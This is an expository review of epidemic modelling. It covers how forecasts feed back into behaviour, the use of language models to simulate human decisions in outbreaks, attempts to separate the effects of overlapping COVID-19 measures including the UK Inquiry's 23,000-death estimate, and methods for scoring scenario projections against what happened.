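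These results assume that researchers know the right equations and measure deaths and contacts exactly, so real estimates will be worse. Governments most need projections before the first peak, when it is still unknown how strongly people will respond. At that stage, a modeller can run separate scenarios for a weak and a strong response, as with the infectious periods that fitted the early data equally well.

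### Projections that change what they project

People also respond to forecasts. If a forecast of a high peak persuades them to stay at home, the peak is lower than forecast. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, add this response to an SIR model with an R0 of 10. Contacts move towards a target level, which falls as current infections rise in one version and as the forecast peak rises in the other. The model recalculates the forecast as contacts change.

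Responding quickly to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and responding to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. The forecast also gave people more time, because it predicted the peak before infections were high. If people took too long to change their habits, neither kind of information made much difference.

Their formulas show how announcing a forecast can make it wrong. Without any response, the peak would be 67% of the population. If forecasters announce 67% and everyone adjusts their contacts at once and then keeps to the new level, the actual peak is about 55%. If they announce 59%, people are a little less careful and the peak is 59%. So an accurate forecast exists, but forecasters can find it only if they know how people will react to it. In practice they do not know this precisely, and people hear several forecasts at once.

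In Record and Pershing's model, a forecast that is too high leads to a lower peak than an accurate forecast would, and one that is too low leads to a higher peak. They ask whether it is ethical for forecasters to exaggerate. They note that trust builds up or wears away over a series of forecasts, which their model leaves out. A public that has heard several exaggerated warnings may ignore the next one.

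The result that alarming forecasts always help follows from the assumption that a higher forecast always means fewer contacts. People could instead hear that a huge wave is unavoidable, conclude that caution is pointless, and keep meeting one another, in which case the forecast would help cause the wave it predicted.

Scenario projections avoid part of the problem, because a projection that assumes no restrictions is not wrong if it leads a government to impose them. But a projection that holds behaviour fixed can still turn out wrong because people respond to it. A projection for "current policies", for example, may frighten people into being more careful even though the policies stay the same.

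### Language models as a source of behaviour

In most agent-based models, the modeller writes the behavioural rules, for example that agents stay at home when local cases pass a threshold. *Agent-Based Modeling of Epidemics* (2025), a review, criticises these rules as often simplistic and rigid. Some researchers have replaced them with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained on enormous amounts of human writing. The researcher describes a person and a situation in words, and the language model returns a decision. According to another review, *Social, mobility and contact networks in shaping health behaviours*, this approach appeals because the modeller does not have to specify in advance which considerations matter or how each person would act.

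Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, used this approach to simulate who reports flu-like symptoms to the health authorities in San Francisco and Atlanta. An earlier version of their simulation used a regression fitted to survey data. In the new version, they described each of the 96 possible combinations of age group, race, sex, education and income to four language models, asked at least five times whether such a person would report, and stored the answers. When an agent falls ill, the program draws one of the stored answers at random, so it doesn't need to query a language model during the simulation. Income and education accounted for most of the differences in reporting. Surveys also link reporting to social position, but this agreement does not show that the simulated differences are the right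 size.

The most thorough test against an actual epidemic is by Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*. They started from diaries in which French people had listed everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. Each simulated week worked like this:

1. Give the language model a diary, the person's age, the restrictions in force and the latest epidemic figures, and ask which of the contacts the person would still have.
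2. Add up the remaining contacts into a table of how often each age group meets each other one.
3. Run an epidemic model for a week with this table.
4. Feed the projected hospital admissions into the next week's prompts.

Mao and colleagues estimated that contacts in France fell from 12.7 a day to between 3.2 and 3.7 during the first lockdown, depending on which of three language models they used. Estimates based on phone mobility gave 3.4. The researchers could not compare either figure with actual contacts because nobody had surveyed the French throughout the period.

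They then made four-week forecasts of hospital admissions from 13 starting dates in the autumn of 2020. The forecasts were scored on a measure that penalises both misses and wide intervals, so lower is better. Those that used a language model averaged 1,298. The same epidemic model with the latest mobility-based contacts held constant scored 2,443, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. The 95% intervals contained the observed admissions 96% of the time, compared with 71% to 83% for the other methods. One week ahead, the best statistical method did just as well. The largest errors came from forecasts that were made shortly before the second lockdown and assumed the old restrictions would continue.

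When the researchers supplied the restrictions that France later imposed, the average error was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four. They also projected that there would have been 46% more admissions over four weeks without the second lockdown, though no data can confirm that number.

It is not clear how much of the improvement comes from the language model. Its main competitor held contacts constant for four weeks, and the comparison did not include a simple feedback formula like the one in SEIRb, which might have done about as well with far less computation. Leakage is another problem, because the language models learned from texts written after 2020 that describe what happened in France. Mao and colleagues left the dates and the name of the disease out of the prompts, and the results hardly changed when they named the episode outright. This is only partly reassuring, because the results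 would also have stayed the same if the models had identified the episode without being told. Settling the question would require a test on a new epidemic.

Another way to test simulated decisions is to compare them with those of real people in the same situation. In *The Epi-LLM Framework*, Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026) used a phone game in which participants at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad faced a simulated outbreak. Each day a player could earn 5 points by quarantining, or 10 or 15 points by staying active and risking infection. A player who died lost everything. The researchers gave language-model agents the health beliefs that players had reported in a survey and had the agents play a 15-day version of the game.

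As in the human game, agents with stronger beliefs about the severity of the disease quarantined more, and the beliefs accounted for a similarly small part of the variation (0.055 on a standard measure, against 0.072 for the humans). But the prompts contained those beliefs, so some link was expected. Among the humans, strong health beliefs also changed how much the cost of quarantine mattered, but the agents did not reproduce this subtler pattern. Telling agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom made no significant difference. Ferencz and colleagues ran each language model only once, and one of the four often gave different answers to identical prompts, so differences between the models may be partly due to chance.

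Movement is easier to check, because phones record it. Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, tested two city simulators driven by a language model against data from about 500 people in each of Paris and Shanghai. The agents had believable routines and made mostly short trips, but distances and timing were far off. In Shanghai, the distribution of trip lengths differed from the real one by 8.7 km on average in one simulator and 4.0 km in the other, compared with 0.5 km between two separate samples of real residents. In Paris, the busiest hour in many areas was 3 to 12 hours off. The simulator with more elaborate prompts got distances closer to reality but kept its agents at home for too long.

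Some of these errors came from the surrounding software, which in one simulator could send a hungry agent to a distant place that did not serve food. Both simulators used a language model from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Conventional agents also differ from real people. LaRock, Zhang and Hackl (2026), in *Do simulated agents move like people?*, found that agents in a standard rule-based model of the Paris region matched broad travel patterns but took fewer long journeys and more predictable routes than real travellers.

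The broader objection is to how researchers check such agents. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review, found that many studies rely on people or other language models to judge whether the output looks human. The feature being checked often has little to do with the mechanism under study. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025), a study of vaccine hesitancy, illustrates the risk. It reports answers that did not fit the agents' demographic profiles and warns against using the results as definitive policy guidance.

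Language-model agents also tend to be too much alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that measured variation among agents found less than in human populations. Judging by Rahmandad and Sterman's comparison, an epidemic among such agents would tend to start too slowly and end with too many infections, even if their average behaviour is right.

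## Separating the effects of policies that overlap

People grow more careful as deaths rise, so the fall in infections after a policy is not all due to that policy. Governments also tend to introduce several measures close together. In March 2020 Britain started a public information campaign on the 4th, told people with symptoms to stay at home on the 13th, advised everyone to work from home on the 16th, closed schools and pubs on the 20th and announced a lockdown on the 23rd. To project what would happen if the government lifted one of these measures, a modeller needs to know how much each one reduced infections.

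Modellers reconstruct that month's infections largely from deaths, which occur about three weeks after infection on average, though the delay varies widely. Even if infections had dropped overnight, the death curve would have bent gradually over several weeks, so the effects of five measures introduced within 19 days would have merged into a single bend.

### One equation for several measures

The usual model assigns each measure *k* a fixed effect α:

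$$\log R_t = \log R_0 - \sum_k \alpha_k x_k(t).$$

Here *x* is 0 before the measure starts and 1 while it is in force. Subtracting α from the natural logarithm of R multiplies R by e^(−α), so an α of 0.43 lowers R by 35%, whatever other measures are in force.

Suppose a government bans public events on day 0 and orders a lockdown on day 3, and R falls from 2.5 to 1.0. The two effects must add up to 0.92, the natural logarithm of 2.5, but either policy could account for all of it. If the ban does, infections stop growing on day 0, whereas if the lockdown does, they grow at 0.3 a day for three more days and level off about 2.5 times higher.

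Even a gap that large can be hidden in the death data, because the modeller knows neither when the epidemic began nor exactly how long infected people take to die. If the epidemic started three days later and people died three days sooner after infection, the lockdown version would produce exactly the same deaths on the same dates. Estimates of the time from infection to death can easily be off by three days.

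Data from more places help separate the effects of policies if governments introduced them in a different order or with longer gaps between them. If a country closed its schools two weeks before its lockdown, its epidemic curve may show two bends. But combining data from different countries works only if each measure has roughly the same effect in all of them.

### Whether effects multiply or add

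The equation also assumes that effects multiply. With an R0 of 2.5 and two measures that each cut transmission by 35%, R falls to 2.5 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 1.06. If the effects add instead, the measures together remove 70% of transmission and R falls to 0.75. With an infectious period of five days, infections grow by about 40% in a month in the first case and fall by almost 80% in the second.

Multiplying makes sense when two measures act independently on the same contacts. If distancing removes 35% of all meetings and masks make the rest 35% less risky, 42% of transmission is left. Adding makes sense when the measures remove different contacts, as closing schools and closing offices do. Two measures can also remove the same contacts. If a ban on events overlaps completely with a stay-at-home order, it adds nothing and R stays at 1.63.

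The difference between multiplying and adding the two effects is R0 times their product. For two cuts of 10% it is 0.025, too small to matter much, but for two cuts of 35% it is 0.31.

If two measures always ran together, the data show only their combined effect. A 58% fall in transmission could come from two cuts of 35% that multiply or two cuts of 29% that add. Both versions match the past equally well, but when the government lifts one measure, R rises to 1.63 in the first version, with infections doubling every 5.5 days, and to 1.78 in the second, with infections doubling every 4.5 days.

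### Lockdowns in 11 European countries

The best-known attempt to separate the effects of overlapping COVID-19 measures is *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, by Flaxman, Ghani and colleagues (2020). They used deaths in 11 countries up to early May 2020 to infer infections several weeks earlier, and estimated the effects of five measures: encouraging distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events and lockdown. They concluded that lockdown had cut transmission by 81% (interval 75% to 87%), but that the other measures had come too close together for their individual effects to be identified.

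They estimated that all the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths. Like Report 9's figure of 510,000 British deaths, this estimate assumes that people would not have become more careful on their own. The paper was still very influential. According to *The coronavirus response*, a critical review of how governments used such models, the Belgian state cited the paper in court as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

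*Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, the March 2020 version of the work, states the assumption on which the result depends, that R changes immediately when a measure starts rather than gradually as people change their habits. If people were already cutting their contacts in the two weeks before a lockdown, such a model has to attribute the resulting decline in R to one of the measures it includes.

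Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the original code and concluded that it could not support claims about individual measures. Their most telling case is Sweden, where R also fell below 1 without a lockdown. The published model could reproduce this because Flaxman and colleagues had added a term that lets the effect of the last measure differ between countries. In Sweden, the last measure was a ban on public events, and the model attributed nearly all of the fall in R to it, although it estimated a negligible effect for the same ban in the other ten countries.

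Swedes may have become cautious for other reasons, and the model attributed this to the most recent measure. That is a simpler explanation than Swedes responding to the ban far more strongly than anyone else. The same could have happened with lockdowns in the other countries. Soltesz and colleagues accepted that the measures together had slowed the epidemic, and they agreed with the Imperial College team that the data could not separate the effects of the four milder ones. The dispute was about whether the data could separate the effect of lockdown.

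Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, fitted two of the Imperial team's own models to data from 14 European countries. In the model based on the dates of the measures, lockdown was again the most effective. In the model based on how much people moved around, lockdown had little or no benefit, because R was usually already low when it began. In a third model that combined the two, bans on public events were the most effective. The mobility model fitted best by the usual statistical criteria.

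This is good evidence that the 81% depends on the choice of model, but weaker evidence that lockdowns did little. Lockdowns work partly by reducing movement, so a model that already includes movement as an explanation will show little additional effect from a lockdown, even where the lockdown caused people to stay at home.

In later work the Imperial team avoided separating the measures. Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19*, estimated how R had changed over time in each country, without assuming what had changed it, and then applied one country's pattern to another. They estimated that British deaths would have roughly doubled with the Swedish pattern, and that Swedish deaths would have more than halved with the British or Danish one. But the method assumes that the British would have behaved like Swedes under Swedish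 rules.

### What more countries can settle

*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner et al., 2021) used data from 41 countries, whose governments had introduced policies in different orders and at different intervals. It found that closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing face-to-face businesses each had a considerable effect. Adding a stay-at-home order to these had comparatively little further effect.

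This conflicts less with the 81% than it seems to, because the size of the effect depends on what "lockdown" means. The whole package of closures and restrictions has a large effect, while a stay-at-home order issued after most other places have closed can add only whatever further reduction is still possible. Britain closed its schools and pubs three days before announcing its lockdown, so it is hard to separate the two effects using British deaths alone.

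Studies agree less on which individual measures worked best. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, cite multi-country studies that rank curfews, lockdowns and limits on gatherings highly, and another, covering 130 countries, that ranks school closures and limits on travel within the country highly. In 2022 *A causal inference approach for estimating effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* still described the contribution of each measure as debated. The evidence supports the claim that several measures together brought R below 1 in most of Europe, but a scenario that lifts only one of them depends on a much less certain estimate of that measure's effect.

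### The 23,000 deaths in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry

This became a question about political responsibility in November 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published more than 800 pages on how the government made its decisions. The executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

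The Inquiry's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths comes from Knock and colleagues, including Neil Ferguson. They fitted an SEIR-type model with age groups, hospitals and care homes to each of England's seven health service regions, using data on deaths, admissions, bed occupancy, tests and antibody surveys. When they reran it with the lockdown a week earlier, deaths up to 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). That interval corresponds to a reduction of about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. With the lockdown a week later, the model gave 132,800 deaths.

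Knock and colleagues described the run simply as locking down a week earlier. Ferguson had given the UK Covid-19 Inquiry a fuller explanation two years before its report, saying the scenario meant "moving all interventions back a week", including the voluntary measures of 16 March (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023*, 2023). The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, confirmed this with him after a complaint. Its director general, Humpherson, warned in a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), that the summary risked misleading readers about what the 23,000 referred to.

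A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose infections doubled every four days until 16 March, which is within the range of 3.7 to 4.2 days that Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, gives with hindsight. Suppose also that new infections halved every 12 days once the lockdown began. The reduction in first-wave infections then depends on what the voluntary measures achieved in the week between:

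| What the measures of 16 March did | Reduction if the lockdown replaces them on 16 March | Reduction if both start a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% |
| Slowed doubling to every 14 days | 40% | 70% |
| Stopped growth | 23% | 70% |

The last column never changes, because moving everything back a week stops the same epidemic at an earlier point in its growth. The Inquiry's wording describes the middle column, while Knock and colleagues calculated the last one. (Their reduction is smaller than 70%, perhaps partly because of care homes, where their model has transmission still rising after the lockdown began.)

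Another model gives a larger estimate for a similar scenario. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, moving the voluntary and mandatory measures forward by a week reduces confirmed cases by 74%, prevents about 34,000 deaths by 1 June, and cuts the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. But both calculations assume that people would have responded as strongly a week earlier. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March, and advice to avoid other people would probably have had less effect on 9 March than it had on 16 March, when the news was much worse.

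### Whether infections were already falling

Wood and Wit (2021) make a more fundamental objection in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*. They rebuilt the model from its first version, described in a 2020 report. In that version, the transmission rate follows straight lines that can change slope on only 12 dates, chosen to match government announcements and measures, so the model cannot represent people becoming more careful on any other date. Wood and Wit replaced the lines with a flexible curve whose shape depends much more on the data.

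Wood and Wit also corrected two delays that Knock and colleagues had assumed. They increased the time from infection to symptoms from 4.6 days to 5.8, and the time from symptoms to hospital admission from four days to 6.5, partly because the four days were a median and the model requires a mean. These corrections place the infection that led to each hospital admission almost four days earlier.

With the flexible curve alone, R was around 1 just before the lockdown instead of far above 1. With the corrected delays as well, R probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown, and infections were already declining. Wood and Wit concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to say how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. They did not claim that the lockdown had no effect.

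A smooth curve can make a sudden drop on 24 March look like a decline that began earlier. Wood and Wit checked for this by weakening the smoothing by a factor of four, and the timing hardly changed. They also cite a random survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started. Judging by these dates, infections peaked about nine days before the lockdown. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood reconstructed infections directly from deaths and found a similar early decline, which did not look as if it would have reversed without a lockdown.

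England may not have been typical. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* compared 19 European countries that locked down in spring 2020 and found that R was significantly above 1 beforehand in 15 of them. R was already clearly below 1 in Denmark and Germany. These estimates rely on smoothed case counts, so it is uncertain whether R fell below 1 before or after lockdown began in countries where the two happened close together, such as Austria and Switzerland.

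If Wood and Wit are right, the bottom row of the table is the closest to what happened. In that case, an earlier lockdown would still have saved lives, but far fewer than if the whole change in behaviour had come a week earlier. Much of that change may have been spontaneous, and a government cannot choose when people become alarmed. Ferguson told the Inquiry that nobody can say whether the measures of 16 March, together with the closing of schools, would have been enough. He argued that there had been no time to wait and see, and that the lockdown did reduce contacts further.

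Evidence from Ireland supports the idea that the value of starting a lockdown earlier depends on what people are already doing. *Estimating time-dependent contact* models the epidemic on both sides of the Irish border. In most cases, starting a lockdown one or two weeks earlier substantially reduced modelled hospital admissions. The effect of a one-week change was inconclusive for the second lockdown, before which contacts had already been falling.

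### How the Inquiry and its critics responded

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary agreed that "established" was too definitive, and noted that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths by that number. He said the point about voluntary measures did not change the Inquiry's position, because Hallett had based her finding on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. His argument supports the conclusion that delay led to more deaths, as does every row of the table, but it does not justify attributing the 23,000 figure to the mandatory lockdown alone.

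Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the 23,000 figure did not come from a peer-reviewed study. This objection goes further than the evidence allows, since Knock and colleagues had published their study in a scientific journal. Their stronger point is that the Inquiry criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts and then presented a scenario as historical fact.

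UnHerd (2025) called the 48% estimate not credible because a meta-analysis had found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. But the average effect of having a lockdown does not measure the effect of a week's difference in timing when infections are doubling every four days, and the model also changed the dates of the voluntary measures. Herby, of the Danish think tank CEPOS, found that not having a lockdown had no significant effect on mortality in Sweden. He suggests that earlier studies partly mistook differences in how far the virus had already spread for effects of policy. This is a reasonable concern about comparing countries, but it does not apply to comparing two dates in one country.

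### Projections for 72 places in 2020

A counterfactual concerns policies whose dates are known, but to project the future a modeller has to guess what the government will do as well as how much difference it will make. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, checked how well such guesses had worked in their own projections. In the summer of 2020 they had used the agent-based model Covasim to help choose sites for trials of the Janssen vaccine. The trials needed places where many people would be catching COVID-19 between 15 September and 31 October.

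The study fitted its model to reported cases and deaths in 72 cities, provinces and other areas in ten countries, and estimated the effect of each past restriction from the same data. It then ran five scenarios for each place. One kept the current restrictions, and the others raised transmission by 10% or 20%, either six or ten weeks after the data ended. Where cases were already surging, it modelled tighter restrictions instead. The projection ranged from the lowest to the highest of the five medians.

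Reported cases fell within these bounds in 27 of the 72 places. The projection was too low in 78% of the others. In Paris, the model projected that 0.41% to 0.52% of the population would test positive over 30 days. The actual figure was 3.7%, even though the data for Paris ran until three weeks before the projection period.

The researchers then tested 17 possible explanations, including testing rates, income, climate and how well the model had fitted past data. The only statistically significant one in the final analysis was whether they had guessed future policy correctly, meaning that restrictions changed in the direction they had assumed and within a month of the assumed date. Of the 51 projections with a correct guess, 25 were within bounds, compared with 2 of the 21 with a wrong guess. After adjusting for other factors, the odds of being within bounds were 15 times higher with a correct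 guess, but the 95% interval is very wide (2.2 to 209) because the estimate depends on those two places. If four of the 21 had been within bounds, the unadjusted odds ratio would have dropped from 9 to 4.

About half of the projections missed even when the guess was right, which is more worrying than a miss after a wrong guess. Houdroge and colleagues think behaviour or health systems may have changed in ways the model did not include, or the new policies may have had more or less effect than earlier ones had suggested.

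The count of 27 may also overstate the model's accuracy, because a wide range is more likely to contain the actual figure. New York's bounds ran from almost zero to 0.64%, and the actual figure was 0.18%. Places where the data ended longer before September were within bounds more often, the opposite of what would happen if accuracy faded with time. A likely reason is that the five scenarios had more time to spread apart.

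## Scoring epidemic projections against events

Wrong guesses about government policy explain only some of the misses in Houdroge and colleagues' projections. A projection can miss because its conditions never occurred, or because the model was wrong about what would follow from them. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) shows that these two errors can cancel out, so that a projection matches events by luck.

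In the running example, a modeller who believes that R0 is 2.5 projects that a lasting 30% cut in contacts from day 14 will leave 71% of the city infected by the end. People actually cut their contacts by 40%, and 73% catch the disease, so the projection looks almost perfect. But R0 was really 3, and with a 30% cut the total would have been 82%. In percentage points:

$$\underbrace{71 - 73}_{\text{visible gap}} = \underbrace{(71 - 82)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(82 - 73)}_{\text{scenario error}}$$

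The model was 11 points too low and the scenario erred by 9 points the other way, so the projection missed the observed outcome by 2 points. Howerton and Lessler argue that the model error matters more, because governments base decisions on what the model projects under each scenario. Nobody can observe the model error directly, because the city never had the 30% cut that the scenario assumed.

### Coverage and the weighted interval score

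Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a projection's intervals. If a model gives a 95% interval for deaths in each of 50 states, and the actual number falls inside it in 40 of them, coverage is 80% and the intervals were too narrow. The 50 states provide less evidence than 50 independent observations would, because an unexpected national wave can push most of them outside their intervals at once. Coverage also doesn't account for width, so intervals from zero to the whole population would have 100% coverage.

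The weighted interval score penalises both misses and width. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the observation *o* with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - o,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(o - u,\,0).$$

The weighted score combines the scores of *K* intervals with the distance between the observation and the median *m*:

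$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac12}\left(\frac12\,|o - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Suppose that two models both project a median of 100 deaths, with 95% intervals of 80 to 120 and 50 to 150. If 130 people die, the first model's interval score is 40 + 40 × 10 = 440, and its weighted score is (15 + 0.025 × 440)/1.5 = 17.3. The second model's interval includes 130, so it gets a lower, and therefore better, weighted score of (15 + 0.025 × 100)/1.5 = 11.7.

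| Projection | Score if 110 die | Score if 130 die |
|---|---|---|
| 100, interval 80 to 120 | 4.0 | 17.3 |
| 100, interval 50 to 150 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 100, no uncertainty | 10.0 | 30.0 |

A narrow interval scores better than a wide one if it contains the observation and usually worse if it doesn't. A projection given as a single number is scored by its absolute error. Evaluations usually combine several intervals, and the American hub uses 11. The score is in the units of the outcome, so large states would dominate an average across states. Researchers therefore often report the ratio of two models' scores.

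### Rerunning the old model

A cleaner test is to rerun the old model with the conditions that actually occurred. In the example, the model projects 59% infected with a 40% cut, so the 14-point gap to the real 73% is all model error. This test works only if someone has measured the actual cut and the modellers use nothing else they have learned since. Howerton and Lessler warn that modellers may have an incentive to use that later knowledge, and suggest building a fast approximation of each model beforehand that could supply its projection for any condition.

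The rerun gives the model's error under the real conditions (14 points), not its error under the original scenario (11 points). Howerton and Lessler compared three ways of estimating the error under the original scenario. They simulated epidemics in 50 places where vaccine coverage was between 30% and 50%, and had models with slightly wrong parameters project each epidemic at exactly 30% and 50%. They had also simulated the true epidemics at those two levels, so they could check the estimates.

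- Scoring only the scenario closest to events gave biased results, because some scenario error remained.
- Rerunning each model at the actual coverage, and fitting a curve to how its errors varied with coverage, reproduced the true distribution of errors in 14 of 20 cases.
- Fitting a statistical model to the actual outcomes, to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50%, did so in 10 of 20.

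They still recommend the third method wherever a good statistical model is possible, because it doesn't depend on an honest rerun. Their test conditions were favorable, since the simulated models had nearly the right structure and the data were perfect.

Refitting a model after the event is a weaker check than rerunning it. *A follow up report validating long term predictions of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Bowie and Friston, 2024) examined year-long predictions for the United Kingdom from a model that includes people's responses to the epidemic. The prediction from October 2021 underestimated deaths by 20%. The one from October 2022 gave about 331,000 deaths between the start of the pandemic and October 2023, compared with 230,000 recorded. The model had followed past deaths closely, so nearly all of the 101,000 extra deaths fall in the year it was predicting. When Bowie and Friston refitted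 the model to the new data, it estimated that about 30% of older adults left home each day, instead of 60%. Less movement may explain the error, but the phone data on movement had ended in October 2022, so the lower figure comes only from the refit.

### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Howerton and colleagues evaluated the 14 rounds that the American hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. Of the 13 models, most were compartmental and two were agent-based.

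To limit scenario error, the researchers scored the scenario closest to events, or two scenarios if the data could not separate them. They also dropped all weeks after a variant missing from the scenarios became dominant. Such variants affected half of the rounds and arrived a mean of 22 weeks, and a median of 16 weeks, into the projection. The hub left one further round unreleased because Omicron appeared first. Howerton and Lessler, who both worked on the evaluation, later found this way of limiting scenario error to be biased, so the scores probably still include some of that error.

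The table compares the hub's ensemble, which pools the teams' probability distributions, with three alternatives. The naive model assumes that the latest numbers will continue. The four-week forecast comes from a separate hub that collects short-range forecasts. A relative score below 1 means the ensemble did better.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
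| Coverage for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's score relative to the naive model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's score relative to the four-week forecast | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The ensemble's intervals were too narrow and missed about one observation in five, four times as many as they should have, but a typical single model missed three in five. The ensemble was also among the best three performers in 39 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. These results are a strong argument for pooling. However, the ensemble sometimes did worse than the naive model, and in its worst round its score for cases was more than three times the naive model's (lower is better).

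The hub's projections scored worse than the four-week forecast, but they were at a disadvantage because they could be many months old, while the forecasters always had data from four weeks before. The hub also had an advantage, because the researchers scored it on whichever scenario turned out closest, while the forecasters had to commit to one future.

If the models were accurate, the projections whose assumed conditions came closest to events should have scored best. They did in only 24 of the 42 combinations. In the others, projections based on less realistic conditions did as well or better, which suggests that errors sometimes cancelled out.

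A hospital may most need to know whether admissions are about to rise. The median projection gave the right direction (up, flat or down over two weeks) 43% of the time, and the four-week forecast did equally well. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and assuming that the current trend continues was right 34% of the time. The ensemble correctly predicted only 24% of rises, and predicted a fall for 23% of them and a flat trend for the rest. Pooling the models may partly explain the missed rises, because the median can stay flat when the models put the same wave in different weeks. Using the 95th percentile instead of the median caught 46% of rises but gave more false alarms.

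The clearest model error came in the summer of 2021, when the projections missed both the timing and size of the Delta wave, although the scenarios had covered the variant's transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues think that vaccine protection waned faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in severity and in the time between one infection and the next, and people changed their behaviour after the quiet early summer. None of these factors varied between the scenarios. The projections did show that a resurgence was likely, and a later round, with more data on Delta, did better.

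The hub did much better with Omicron that winter. Its assumptions about transmissibility and severity bracketed the later estimates, and its projections followed the weekly numbers closely over three months. For cases and admissions, they outperformed the four-week forecasts. Early data from South Africa helped the designers, and differences between states mattered less because Omicron evaded existing immunity. Howerton and colleagues add that behaviour was relatively stable, but say they do not fully know why the projections were so good.

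Projections in the next round, in 2022, did poorly even though all of the teams used the same average duration and minimum level of immunity, both consistent with later studies. Some models were very sensitive to how immunity declined toward that minimum. Projections from the last three rounds scored well and anticipated the size of later waves better than their timing.

Short-range forecasts without scenarios also perform poorly when conditions change quickly. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers the American influenza forecasting hub. In the second season, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained as few as 29% of a week's observations for forecasts one week ahead and 15% for forecasts four weeks ahead. These results do not test scenario projections for influenza, but they suggest that not all of the COVID-19 hub's overconfidence came from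 projecting months ahead.

### Omicron in England, December 2021

When Omicron reached England, the government had to decide whether to go beyond "Plan B", which asked people to work from home and wear masks in most indoor public places. Groups at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick prepared scenarios for SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group. *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues) presents the LSHTM projections, which varied how far Omicron evades immunity and how well boosters work. The Warwick group varied the strength of the restrictions and the severity of Omicron, meaning the risk that an infected person needs hospital treatment.

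The government kept Plan B and imposed nothing further. According to *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, daily admissions peaked at a seven-day average of 2,040 on 1 January 2022, and deaths at 253 on 19 January. Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, collect the projections for admissions:

| Projection | Conditions | Peak admissions a day |
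|---|---|---|
| LSHTM, 11 December | Optimistic, no further restrictions | 1,500–3,700 |
| LSHTM, 11 December | Pessimistic, no further restrictions | 5,000–10,000 |
| LSHTM, 23 December | Optimistic | 4,000–7,000 |
| LSHTM, 23 December | Pessimistic | 9,000–18,000 |
| Warwick, 23 December | Plan B only, half the severity of Delta | 13,600 (9,300–21,300) |
| Warwick, 23 December | Strongest extra restrictions, half the severity of Delta | 1,850 (1,200–3,200) |
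| Recorded | Plan B only | 2,040 |

LSHTM's first optimistic range contained the actual peak, but the revision twelve days later moved away from it. For the whole season, LSHTM's pessimistic case was 492,000 admissions and 74,800 deaths. The admissions figure was far too high, because even 2,116 admissions a day, the highest average of that winter and spring, would have totalled only about 320,000 over the five months. Simmons's Spectator article *Sage ‘scenarios’ vs actual* gives the projected peak in deaths as 600 to 6,000 a day. The recorded peak of 253 was below that range.

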